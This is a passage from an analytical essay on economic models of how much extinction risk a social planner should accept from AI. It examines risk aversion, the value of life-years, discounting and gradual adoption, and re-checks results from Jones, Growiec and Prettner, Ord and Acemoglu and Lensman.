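AI may also raise the limit on how good life can be by creating new products. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person today can live better than one a thousand years ago, because medicines, foods and electronics now exist that no money could buy then. Suppose that, on top of the tenfold rise in consumption, new products add one year's worth of current consumption to the value of every year of life. With v at 6, the tolerable risk becomes 35.5%, 24.1% and 19.9% for γ of 1, 2 and 3. It still falls as γ rises, but never below 14.3%, the risk that would be tolerable for the new products alone.

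### When AI also lengthens lives

Longer lives have the same effect as new products, and it can be much larger. If AI makes everyone live L times as long, as well as making them x times as rich, then

p\* = 1 − v / (L × (v + G))

Since G cannot be negative, the tolerable risk can never be lower than 1 − 1/L. If lifespans double, it is at least 50% at any γ. If v is also 6 and consumption rises tenfold, it is 63.9%, 56.5% and 53.8% for γ of 1, 2 and 3. The tolerable risk still falls as γ rises, but no longer by enough to change many decisions. A planner who faces a risk of 10%, or even 50%, adopts AI in all three cases.

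Even small gains in lifespan can be worth as much as large gains in wealth. When γ is 2 and v is 6, infinite wealth makes each year of life one-sixth better, which is worth the same as living one-sixth longer, to 93 instead of 80. When γ is 3, infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 7.7%, while a 10% longer life justifies a risk of up to 9.1% with no gain in wealth.

Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being "in the same units". A person's chance of surviving the next 40 years depends on the sum of the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and the yearly chance of extinction. If AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes from 1% to 0.5%, it can raise the yearly chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points without changing anyone's chance of survival. Each extra dollar of consumption, by contrast, adds less to welfare than the one before.

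In Jones's fuller model, AI may halve yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the tolerable risks with and without that improvement:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
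| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The minimum is now 25% instead of 50%, because the planner discounts the extra years, most of which lie far in the future. With 10% growth and halved mortality, raising γ from about 1 to 2 still halves the tolerable risk, but raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 2.5 percentage points. With γ at 3, the health benefits of AI raise the tolerable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%.

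However, this large effect depends on an assumption about births. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year and holds the birth rate constant when mortality falls, so the population grows faster forever. Jones argues that the result doesn't depend on this, and gives another example where the same number of people are born each year and life expectancy doubles. A planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50% in exchange for the doubled life expectancy, but the population grows in this example too, ending up twice as large.

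If the birth rate fell by as much as mortality, each person would live longer but fewer people would be born, and the population would follow the same path as without the health improvements. The planner's total would not change, because Jones's formula contains only the difference between mortality and the birth rate. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, the tolerable risk would drop from 29.0% back to 4.9%. Longer lives also add nothing for a planner who maximises average welfare among the people alive at each moment, another aim that Growiec and Prettner discuss. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would still see a large benefit, since those people would get the extra years. The minimum of 25% or 50% therefore holds for any γ but depends on whose welfare counts.

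It also disappears if extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would not. One reason, which *The Paradox of Doom* also gives, is that extinction leaves no descendants. Suppose the planner counts the end of humanity as a further loss ten times as large as all the welfare on the present path. With doubled lifespans and a tenfold rise in consumption, the tolerable risk then drops to 13.8%, 10.6% and 9.6% for γ of 1, 2 and 3. The choice of γ therefore matters again at an actual risk of 10%, which is tolerable if γ is 1 or 2 but not if it is 3.

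In all these figures, a person's 150th year also counts as much as their 50th. In work on the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers planners for whom later years add less value.

### When a higher γ raises the tolerable risk

The cases so far assume that people keep at least today's consumption if the planner declines AI. But a planner might fear that without AI, an ageing population or dwindling resources would make everyone poorer. A high γ makes gains above today's level worth little, but it also makes losses below that level very harmful. For someone with half of today's consumption, an extra dollar is worth twice as much as it is to someone at today's level when γ is 1, four times as much when γ is 2 and eight times as much when γ is 3.

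Suppose that consumption would fall to a fraction y of today's level without AI. The yearly loss of welfare is

D = ∫ s^(−γ) ds, taken from y to 1

which rises with γ. The tolerable risk becomes

p\* = (G + D) / (v + G)

A higher γ now lowers G but raises D, so the tolerable risk can move either way. If AI only prevented consumption from halving, G would be zero, and the tolerable risk would rise from 11.6% to 16.7% to 25.0% as γ went from 1 to 2 to 3. A planner with a higher γ accepts more risk to avoid becoming poorer, even though the same planner accepts less risk to become richer. If AI prevented the halving and also raised consumption tenfold, the tolerable risk would fall from 36.1% to 27.5% and then rise to 30.7% over the same values of γ.

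The reversal occurs only if the decline is fairly likely or severe. With only a one-in-ten chance that consumption would halve without AI, the three figures would be 28.6%, 14.5% and 9.9%, close to those with no decline.

But many people are already in the position of someone whose consumption has halved. Jones sets v to 6 for an American with average consumption of about $40,000, and the welfare formula then determines v for everyone else. Jones concludes that poor people would accept more risk from AI than rich people, and that people who are very risk averse would accept much less. The first part follows from the model at every γ from 1 to 3, but the second does not hold for the poor. The next table shows the extinction risk that people at four levels of consumption would accept if AI made each of them ten times as rich:

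| Consumption today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 32% | 45% | 85% |
| $20,000 | 30% | 26% | 31% |
| $40,000 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| $80,000 | 26% | 6% | 2% |

A higher γ makes people more cautious at $40,000 and above but much less cautious at $12,000, because v drops steeply as consumption falls when γ is high. With γ at 3, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to someone with $40,000, but less than a tenth of a year's consumption to someone with $12,000. Below about $11,000, the formula implies that life is worse than death.

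This is hard to believe, and the 85% should not be taken as evidence of what poor people want. Jones, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, notes that v should arguably never be less than 1, since anyone would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it. With γ at 3, the formula gives v below 1 for everyone below about $19,000. But the reversal also occurs when v is above 1. At $12,000, v is slightly above 1 when γ is 2, and the accepted risk is higher than when γ is 1. At $20,000, v is above 1 in all three columns, yet the accepted risk falls and then rises as γ increases.

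If researchers measured v separately at each income and held it fixed while changing γ, the proof would apply to every row, and the accepted risk would fall from left to right. So whether accepted risk rises or falls with γ for poor people depends on how the value of a life-year varies with income. A planner for the whole world would need to know this relationship, which researchers cannot infer from a figure for the average American.

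### Estimates of γ

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies of how people's consumption responds to the returns on their savings and investments. It includes only studies that separate dislike of risk from willingness to shift consumption between years. The earlier working paper, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports a median raw estimate of 1.26 in economics journals and 17.8 in finance journals.

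These figures are probably too high. Researchers and journals tend to discard estimates that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign, which leaves too many large ones in print. Elminejad and colleagues find that this exaggerates the average about sevenfold. After correcting for it, they put average risk aversion at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the method. Economists who simply assume a value for their models most often choose 10, and many cite a 1985 paper that proposed 10 as a reasonable upper bound.

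Elminejad and colleagues warn against taking the average of 1 in economics as support for the version of Jones's model that accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. In the standard formula, a γ of 1 also implies that people are quite willing to move consumption from one year to another when interest rates change. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek found that they are only about a third as willing as that, which corresponds to a γ of 3. No single γ therefore fits both the economics evidence on risk and the evidence on timing.

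Studies of how the value of a dollar varies between rich and poor offer another way to estimate γ. The economist writing for Equitable Growth gives a dollar a weight of 5 for someone with about $14,000 a year and 0.2 for someone with $140,000. The value of a dollar therefore falls 25-fold as income rises tenfold, which implies a γ of 1.4. But Hammitt (2026) points out that every method of estimating this relationship needs strong assumptions, which researchers do not always recognise, and suggests that choosing the weights must therefore be a matter of judgment.

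Together, these sources make any γ from 1 to 7 defensible. For a tenfold rise in consumption with v at 6 and no change in lifespan, the tolerable risk is 27.7% at a γ of 1, 20% at 1.4 and 2.7% at 7. A planner who believes the actual risk is 10% should adopt AI if γ is below about 2.4 and decline if γ is higher, so the evidence doesn't settle the decision even when every other input is known. If AI also doubled lifespans and the planner counted the extra years in full, the same planner would adopt it at any γ in the range.

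It also matters whose γ the model uses. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 for a planner who acts for everyone. But they think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They therefore use γ of 1 or below to model a world in which such people choose for everyone. The studies that Elminejad and colleagues reviewed also tend to find much lower risk aversion among people who own shares. For the same tenfold rise in consumption, a company head with a γ of 1 would accept an extinction risk of up to 27.7%, while a member of the public with the same v and a γ of 3 would accept at most 7.6%.

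## Does it matter how much the future is discounted?

Planners with discount rates of 1% and 5% make the same decision about AI if it would multiply welfare by the same factor in every future year. If the benefits build up gradually, the rate matters, and a lower rate can increase or decrease the tolerable risk, depending on γ and on when the danger comes. Extinction risk can also make people discount the future more, but this weakens the case for preventing extinction only under some assumptions.

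### Why the discount rate can cancel

The discount rate, ρ, usually has the largest effect on any comparison that involves the far future. Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* gives the example that, at 1% a year, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts for less than one year of the same damage today. Almost all philosophers think the rate should be zero, while economists tend to use a higher one, so many disputes about growth and existential risk are really disputes about ρ. Ord was therefore surprised that ρ drops out of Jones's simplest model, and worked out how far the result extends.

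Let u(t) be the welfare of a typical person at time t, n(t) the number of people alive, and d(t) the weight that the planner gives to welfare at that time. A constant discount rate makes d(t) equal to e^(−ρt), but the weights could follow any other pattern. Without AI, the future is worth

V = ∫ d(t) × n(t) × u(t) dt

Now suppose that AI makes life k times as good at every moment. Since k is a constant, it comes outside the integral, and the future with AI is worth kV. If humanity survives the adoption of AI with probability s, and extinction has a value of zero, adoption is worth s × k × V. The planner should adopt if

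s × k × V > V, or s > 1/k

V cancels, and so does everything inside the integral. Two planners with different discount rates may therefore disagree enormously about the value of the future and still agree about the gamble. The same is true if one planner expects eight billion people and the other expects trillions, or if one adds up everyone's welfare and the other averages it at each moment. Later dangers also cancel, because the chance that humanity survives them until time t multiplies welfare at time t on both paths and so becomes part of V.

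The result holds only if AI raises welfare by the same proportion at every date, the population and the later risk of extinction stay unchanged, and the danger comes at the moment of adoption. V must also be finite, but this condition matters less than the others because, as Ord points out in reply to a reader, the AI path is worth exactly k times as much as the other over any finite period, however long. The result also holds if the catastrophe leaves people alive with a fraction f of their welfare. The planner then needs a probability of at least (1 − f)/(k − f) of avoiding the catastrophe, and this threshold doesn't depend on the discount rate.

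How long to wait for a safer AI does depend on discounting, as Ord acknowledges. Suppose AI would raise consumption tenfold and waiting would cut the extinction risk from 5% to 4%. With γ at 2 and v at 6, k is 1.15, and the planner would wait up to 117 years at a discount rate of 0.1%, 12 years at 1%, and a little over two years at 5%.

### When the benefits build up

In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI makes nobody richer on the day of its adoption. The gap between the two paths opens as the economy grows, so the ratio of welfare with AI to welfare without it, k(t), changes over time. Ord's formula still works if an average replaces the constant:

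p\* = 1 − 1/k̄

Here k̄ is the average of k(t) over all future years, with each year weighted by the discounted welfare it would have without AI. A lower discount rate moves weight towards later years. This raises the tolerable risk only if AI makes a larger proportional difference in later years than in earlier ones.

The next table gives k(t) when AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and v is 6:

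| Years after adoption | k(t) with γ = 1 | k(t) with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 3.05 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 4.65 | 1.03 |
| 200 | 6.95 | 1.004 |

When γ is 1, the advantage of AI keeps growing, and k(t) approaches 17, the ratio of the two growth rates. When γ is 2, AI brings people close to the ceiling on welfare within about a decade, and people on the path without AI then slowly catch up. A patient planner gives more weight to the later centuries, when the two paths hardly differ, and the gamble puts all of those centuries at risk.

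Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because a lower discount rate makes the fruits of fast growth more valuable. That is true, but a lower rate also makes the future that humanity could lose more valuable. Their results for 30% growth show both effects:

| Discount rate | Tolerable risk, γ = 1 | Tolerable risk, γ = 1.5 | Tolerable risk, γ = 2 |
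|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.080% | 0.00020% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.00071% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.280% | 0.00115% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.278% | 0.00127% |

Growiec and Prettner say that lowering the discount rate raises the tolerable risk. They use five growth rates and four discount rates (5%, 3%, 1% and 0.2%), which gives 15 comparisons between one discount rate and the next lower one. The tolerable risk rises in all 15 when γ is 1, but it falls in ten of them when γ is 1.5 and in 14 when γ is 2. Their statement fails even at their own baseline, where γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%.

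A short calculation shows where the direction changes. With γ at 2, the tolerable risk is

p\* = ρ(g_AI − g) / [(ρ + g)(vρ + (v + 1)g_AI)]

where g and g_AI are again the growth rates without and with AI. The tolerable risk is close to zero when ρ is close to zero, rises to a peak as ρ increases, and then falls. The peak comes at

ρ = √(g × g_AI × (1 + 1/v))

Growiec and Prettner's formula makes v so large at γ = 2 that the last factor is practically 1, so the turning point is close to √(g × g_AI). That is a discount rate of 3.0% if AI brings 5% growth, 4.2% if it brings 10%, and 7.2% if it brings 30%. They use discount rates of at most 5%, so most of their results lie below the turning point, where a lower discount rate reduces the tolerable risk. With γ at 1.5, the turning points are about half as high.

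Setting v to 6 instead of 47,000 moves the turning point by 8%, so the inflated value of life that makes the sizes in this table unreliable has almost no effect on the direction. With v at 6, γ at 2 and 30% growth, the tolerable risk falls from 8.7% to 7.8%, then 4.8%, then 1.4% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%.

Evidence on how much people discount the future doesn't settle which side of the turning point is relevant. *The Paradox of Doom* cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, whereas macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. At 30% growth and γ = 2, the turning point lies between these two rates. But a planner who thinks in centuries would hardly use 33%, and for anyone choosing between 5% and 1%, the direction is clear once γ is known.

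When γ is below 1, welfare can grow faster than the planner discounts it, which makes total discounted welfare infinite. Growiec and Prettner report results for γ = 0.7 with 20 pairs of growth and discount rates. In 12 pairs, only the AI path has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. In five others, both paths have infinite value, and they leave the tolerable risk undefined. Comparing the paths over longer and longer finite periods, as Ord suggests, would resolve these five cases in favour of AI, because the AI path's advantage grows without limit.

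### When extinction comes later

Growiec and Prettner's other calculation gives a much firmer result. If AI is certain to kill everyone at some later date, a more patient planner always insists on a later date. With 30% growth, the planner requires the following number of years before extinction:

| Discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 | 6,551 |
| 1% | 85 | 1,186 |
| 3% | 42 | 379 |
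| 5% | 30 | 225 |

The direction is the same at every γ and every growth rate they try. To see why, suppose the planner is indifferent about an AI that will end humanity in year T. All the gains from AI come before year T and all the losses after it. A lower discount rate gives the losses more weight relative to the gains, so the planner declines. This argument requires only that people are at least as well off with AI as without it until year T, and that life without AI would have been worth living afterwards. A planner who doesn't discount at all would refuse the AI however late T is, because an endless future is worth infinitely more than a finite one.

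When γ is 1.5 or 2, these results add almost no information to those for immediate risk. By the time of extinction, people are so close to the ceiling on welfare that losing everything in year T is as bad as an immediate extinction risk of e^(−ρT). For γ = 2 and a 3% discount rate, T is 379 and e^(−ρT) is 0.00115%, the same as the tolerable risk in the earlier table. So the agreement between the two sets of results doesn't independently confirm the planner's caution.

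A lower discount rate also makes the planner less tolerant of a continuing danger. Suppose the yearly hazard rises with consumption up to a ceiling. With γ = 1 and 30% growth, the highest ceiling the planner accepts falls from 2.0% a year at a 5% discount rate to 0.4% a year at a 0.2% discount rate. Growiec and Prettner's results show a fall at every γ, because the chance of having survived keeps shrinking as time passes.

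If AI might cause extinction after 50 years but isn't certain to, more patience can make the planner either more or less willing to accept the risk, even at γ = 1. With 30% growth, the planner accepts any probability of the later extinction at a 3% discount rate, up to 84% at 1%, and up to 89% at 0.2%. The first 50 years bring only gains. For a long time after that, the risk outweighs the extra wealth, but in the very distant future any survivors would be so rich that their gains outweigh the risk. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% shifts weight to the middle period, and lowering it further to 0.2% shifts weight to the last.

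### Less discounting and longer lives

In Jones's fuller model, a more patient planner tolerates less risk from AI if AI brings infinite consumption at once and has no effect on lifespans. The advantage of AI is then greatest on the first day and shrinks as consumption grows on the path without it. With γ at 2, Jones lowers the discount rate, net of the birth rate, from 1% to −0.45%, and the tolerable risk drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. The tolerable risk approaches zero as the effective discount rate, which also includes mortality, approaches zero.

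If AI also halves mortality, the same reduction in discounting raises the tolerable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so the population after 500 years is 12 times as large as it would be without the health improvements. AI's total advantage therefore grows over time instead of shrinking, which makes the gamble more attractive when the future is discounted less. If births fell along with deaths, discounting less would again lower the tolerable risk.

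Extra lives therefore cause the reversal, and the planner's attitude to population matters more here than the discount rate. Bostrom's work on the timing of superintelligence contains a separate reversal in the effect of discounting.

### Does extinction risk weaken the case for preventing extinction?

Economists often include the chance of extinction in the discount rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of the *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, which put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

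In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner conclude from this practice that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily and so have less reason to invest in it. Since preventing extinction is such an investment, the people in the most danger would have the weakest incentive to prevent it.

The argument starts from a model in which everyone faces a constant yearly risk of dying, m, and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, M. These risks are the only reason people discount future welfare. A selfish person multiplies next year's welfare by (1 − M)(1 − m), and doesn't care which risk causes their death. Someone who cares equally about descendants multiplies it by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. When births replace deaths, this equals 1 − M, so the extinction risk is the only remaining reason to discount.

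For example, suppose m is 1% and people raise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.1% to 2%. In a stable population, the discount rate of someone who cares fully about descendants rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. *The Paradox of Doom* also considers a gene's chances of being passed on. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so one birth for every death doesn't fully make up for mortality, but extinction risk still adds to the discount rate in full.

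This part of the argument is sound for investments that don't affect the risk. A sea wall that will be useful in 50 years is worth less if humanity has a 61% chance of lasting that long than if it has a 95% chance. But the model assumes that M is constant, so it leaves out spending that would lower M. As an exception to their conclusion, Growiec and Prettner allow that people might support an intervention if they believed it would reduce the risk. That exception covers nearly every measure anyone would propose for preventing extinction.

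Adding such a measure to the model shows when the paradox holds. Suppose that each year of human existence is equally good, that the discount rate apart from extinction risk is 1%, and that M is constant. The future is then worth 1/(0.01 + M) years of current welfare. The next table shows how much a permanent reduction in M would add:

| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future, in years | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.1 points | Gain from halving the risk |
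|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 2.6 | 16.7 |
| 2% | 33.3 | 1.1 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 0.1 | 7.6 |

A safety measure that cuts the yearly risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, as the paradox implies. A measure that halves the risk is worth about four times as much when the yearly risk is 1% as when it is 0.1%, and its value starts to fall only once the yearly risk is well above the discount rate. A technique that prevents a given share of accidents would also reduce risk proportionally. Whether greater danger makes a safety measure more or less valuable therefore depends on how the measure reduces risk, which can't be inferred from the discount rate.

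Philosophers have reached a similar puzzle with a different argument. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that in a simple model the value of reducing existential risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Suppose that every century carries the same risk r and is worth one unit if humanity survives it. Surviving this century is then worth an expected 1/r units. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by r/10, so it is worth r/10 × 1/r, or a tenth of a unit, whether r is 2% or 20%. *High risk, low reward* goes further, arguing that across a range of assumptions, lowering the risk is worth much less if the risk is high.

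Both results depend heavily on how much risk remains later. If this century's risk is 20% but every later century's is only 0.1%, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 units rather than 5. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 20 units, 200 times as much as before. *The Paradox of Doom* also relies on a lasting risk. A one-time risk when AI is adopted reduces the expected value of all later years by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how people weigh those years against each other.

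Whether the danger will pass is an empirical question, not one about discounting. Ord would discount only for the chance of catastrophe, and *The discount rate is not zero* explains that this chance must vary over time. The essay calls it unrealistic to expect the risk to fall to zero after a few dangerous centuries. But the calculation above needs only a large fall. Even a fall to 1% a century would make the reduction in that calculation worth 20 times as much as under a constant 20% risk.

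Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, study a planner who can lower the risk of an abrupt climate catastrophe by cutting emissions. They add the hazard of catastrophe to the discount rate. This raises the rate, as in *The Paradox of Doom*, but also makes it depend on policy. They find that the planner should eventually stop emissions altogether, so that the risk disappears in the long run. Economic growth strengthens the case for doing this.

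*The Paradox of Doom* also finds that people in an unregulated economy ignore the effect of emissions on the discount rate, because everyone shares the danger. A person whose emissions barely change the risk has good reason to take it as given and become more impatient. This makes the paper more convincing as an explanation of why individuals and markets neglect extinction risk than as a claim about what a planner should do.

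### Caution about the whole future

All the calculations so far assume that the planner is neutral towards risks to humanity's total welfare. Without discounting, such a planner is indifferent between 100 more good years for certain and a coin toss between none and 200. *On the Value of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) compares this planner with one who prefers the certain 100 years.

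Without pollution, the two planners can behave identically at the same interest rate. Once pollution raises the chance of a collapse, the cautious planner recommends a much stricter policy. Interest rates in normal times therefore cannot be used to choose between the planners, even if they fit a particular discount rate well.

This kind of caution can also make the acceptable risk depend on the discount rate, in which case Ord's invariance no longer holds. One simple way to model the caution is to have the planner value a future with total discounted welfare V at 1 − e^(−V). If AI would make life twice as good, Ord's planner accepts up to a 50% risk of extinction at any discount rate. The cautious planner accepts at most 27% if V is 1 without AI. Halving the discount rate doubles V when welfare and population are constant, and the cautious planner's limit then falls to 12%.

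## Should a faster-growing technology be adopted more slowly?

In Growiec and Prettner's one-time gamble, faster growth under AI raises the tolerable risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that society should adopt a new technology more slowly the faster it grows. Their result requires that the damages from a disaster grow with the technology and exceed everything it produces. Even then, in their numerical example, the result holds only when growth is close to the discount rate.

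### A technology that may turn out to be harmful

The economy in this model has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI. The productivity of the old technology, Q_O, grows at a rate g_O, and that of the new one, Q_N, grows faster, at g_N. With probability μ, the new technology is harmful, in which case a disaster will eventually strike, with a chance of λ per year. The disasters Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind are misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and mass unemployment.

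Once the disaster strikes, every sector that uses the new technology suffers annual damages of d × Q_N, where d varies across sectors. The planner would like to return all these sectors to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

Every year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, μ falls to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. The planner gains this confidence even if no sector uses the technology, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

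### The adoption threshold

A sector that uses the new technology produces α × Q_N a year. The planner adopts it in that sector when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that the disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The bracket is what the sector would then lose: all the future output of the old technology, plus the amount by which future damages exceed the output of the new one. Solving for d gives the paper's equation 8:

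(L − α) / (ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − g_O)

Here q is the logarithm of Q_N/Q_O. The planner uses the new technology in every sector where d is below the adoption threshold L.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth can lower this threshold. First, damages grow as fast as the technology does, so a sector that cannot switch back loses more. Second, faster growth puts more of the technology's discounted value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. At a 4% discount rate, one year's output is 1.4% of the discounted value of all the technology's future output if growth is 2.6%, and 0.2% if growth is 3.8%.

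### Growth of 2.6% and 3.8%

These are the two growth rates in the paper's example. The old technology grows at 2%, both start with the same productivity, and α is 1. Damages range evenly across sectors from one to five times output, and half of the sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. The initial 20% chance of disaster is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman also want to include lesser harms. Equation 8 then gives the share of sectors that should use the new technology:

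| Year | Chance that the technology is harmful | Adoption at 2.6% growth | Adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts in year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower-growing one, because the faster one soon outperforms the old technology. The slower-growing technology overtakes the faster one just before year 22.

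By year 40, adopting the faster technology raises a sector's output by 51% of Q_N, compared with 21% for the slower one. But if damages last forever, each unit of damages above output is equivalent to losing 500 years of current output with the faster technology (3.8% growth), compared with 71 years with the slower one (2.6% growth). Because the faster technology's potential loss is seven times as large but its gain is only 2.4 times as large, the planner accepts damages of up to 2.2 times output from it, compared with 4.1 times from the slower one.

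This pattern illustrates the paper's Proposition 2. Faster growth directly lowers the threshold, but it also indirectly raises it by widening the productivity gap between the technologies. The proposition shows that the direct effect is larger after some critical date, and that this date comes sooner when growth is faster.

### Between the two growth rates

Acemoglu and Lensman write that the indirect effect can dominate only over short horizons. In their example, however, the critical date is about year 10 at 3.8% growth, year 35 at 3.0% and year 251 at 2.6%. Every sector has adopted the slower technology by year 43, so a small increase in growth from 2.6% never slows adoption at all. Other growth rates make the pattern clearer:

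| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Adoption in year 40 | Last sectors adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Year 31 | 22% | Year 55 |
| 2.6% | Year 18 | 78% | Year 43 |
| 3.0% | Year 13 | 92% | Year 41 |
| 3.4% | Year 11 | 74% | Year 44 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | 30% | Year 59 |

Adoption in year 40 rises with the growth rate up to about 3% and falls above that. A reader who saw only the paper's two curves could easily but wrongly conclude that faster growth slows adoption throughout this range.

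The fall occurs because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2 between the two curves. Proposition 2 also shows that adoption at any given date falls to zero as growth approaches the discount rate. Raising the discount rate from the published example's 4% to 5%, with everything else unchanged, reverses the comparison. The faster-growing technology is then ahead at every date until its adoption is complete, which takes about 32 years, compared with 36 for the slower one.

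### How large the damages must be

In this model, damages are "large" if they are at least as great as the sector's entire output from the new technology. If a disaster destroyed exactly what the sector produced and did no other harm, d would equal α, the term containing ρ − g_N would drop out of the adoption rule, and faster growth would only bring adoption forward. This is the case for the first sectors to adopt in the table above, so their dates keep getting earlier.

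Proposition 4 shows that faster growth speeds adoption when damages are smaller than output. Consider a sector where a disaster would cost half of output every year. Once the new technology is twice as productive as the old one, the sector is better off keeping it even after a disaster, so being unable to switch back no longer matters. The new technology reaches that point after 116 years at 2.6% growth, but after 39 years at 3.8%.

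The result also reverses if damages are large at first but don't grow with the technology. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman fix the damages at one to five times initial output and find that faster growth then always speeds adoption. Faster growth still reduces the loss from a short delay in that version, so the paper's second reason for slower adoption is not enough on its own. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their main assumption by arguing that many feared harms from AI would grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but it would have to be checked for each harm.

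Uncertainty about the size of the damages favours waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman note that any chance of large damages makes it optimal to wait longer, even if the expected damages are small, because the planner may be unable to undo adoption.

A more robust result is that a company adopts a new technology at least as early as the planner would if it keeps all the output but bears only part of the damages. This holds at any growth rate and for both large and small damages. The size of the difference depends on how much of the damage companies ignore. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, companies count damages of four times output as two times output, and count damages equal to output in full. In year 30, these companies have adopted the slower-growing technology in 92% of sectors, compared with 29% under the planner. For the faster-growing technology, the figures are 37% and 14%.

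The result depends on companies keeping all the benefits. If much of the benefit went to customers or competitors, companies might adopt the technology too slowly instead.

### How the abstract changed

In the abstract of their July 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) described the best path of adoption as "gradual and convex", meaning that adoption speeds up over time. They also wrote that higher growth slows adoption if damages are proportional to the technology's productivity gains. In the 2024 journal abstract, they called the path "typically convex" and limited the second claim to damages that are "large and proportional" to productivity. They had already made both changes in a revised draft from November 2023.

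The mathematics behind the condition on damages had not changed. The working paper's introduction mentioned large damages, and its appendix covered both cases in which the direction reverses. But a reader of only the 2023 abstract would have applied the result to small damages, where it is wrong. The journal version also moved the small-damages case from the appendix into the main text, as Proposition 4.

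The word "typically" reflects a similar limit. Adoption eventually speeds up if sectors differ in how much damage a disaster would do, but it can slow down over time if they differ instead in how useful the technology is to them. The working paper also reversed one of the conditions for accelerating adoption. Its text required the new technology's growth advantage to be above a certain level, but the proof in its appendix required it to be below that level. The journal version corrects this.

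Even the statement in the new abstract is broader than the result, because it has no condition on time or on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. Without one of these conditions, it fails for growth rates between 2.6% and 3% in the paper's example.

### Growth above the discount rate, and aversion to risk

Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution, and several of their assumptions matter for AI. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future is infinite. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, but even their baseline is 4–5%. They also report a forecast of 10–15% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If such growth lasted, the model would not work with a 4% discount rate. It could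 still cover a temporary boom, but only with a different version of the equations.

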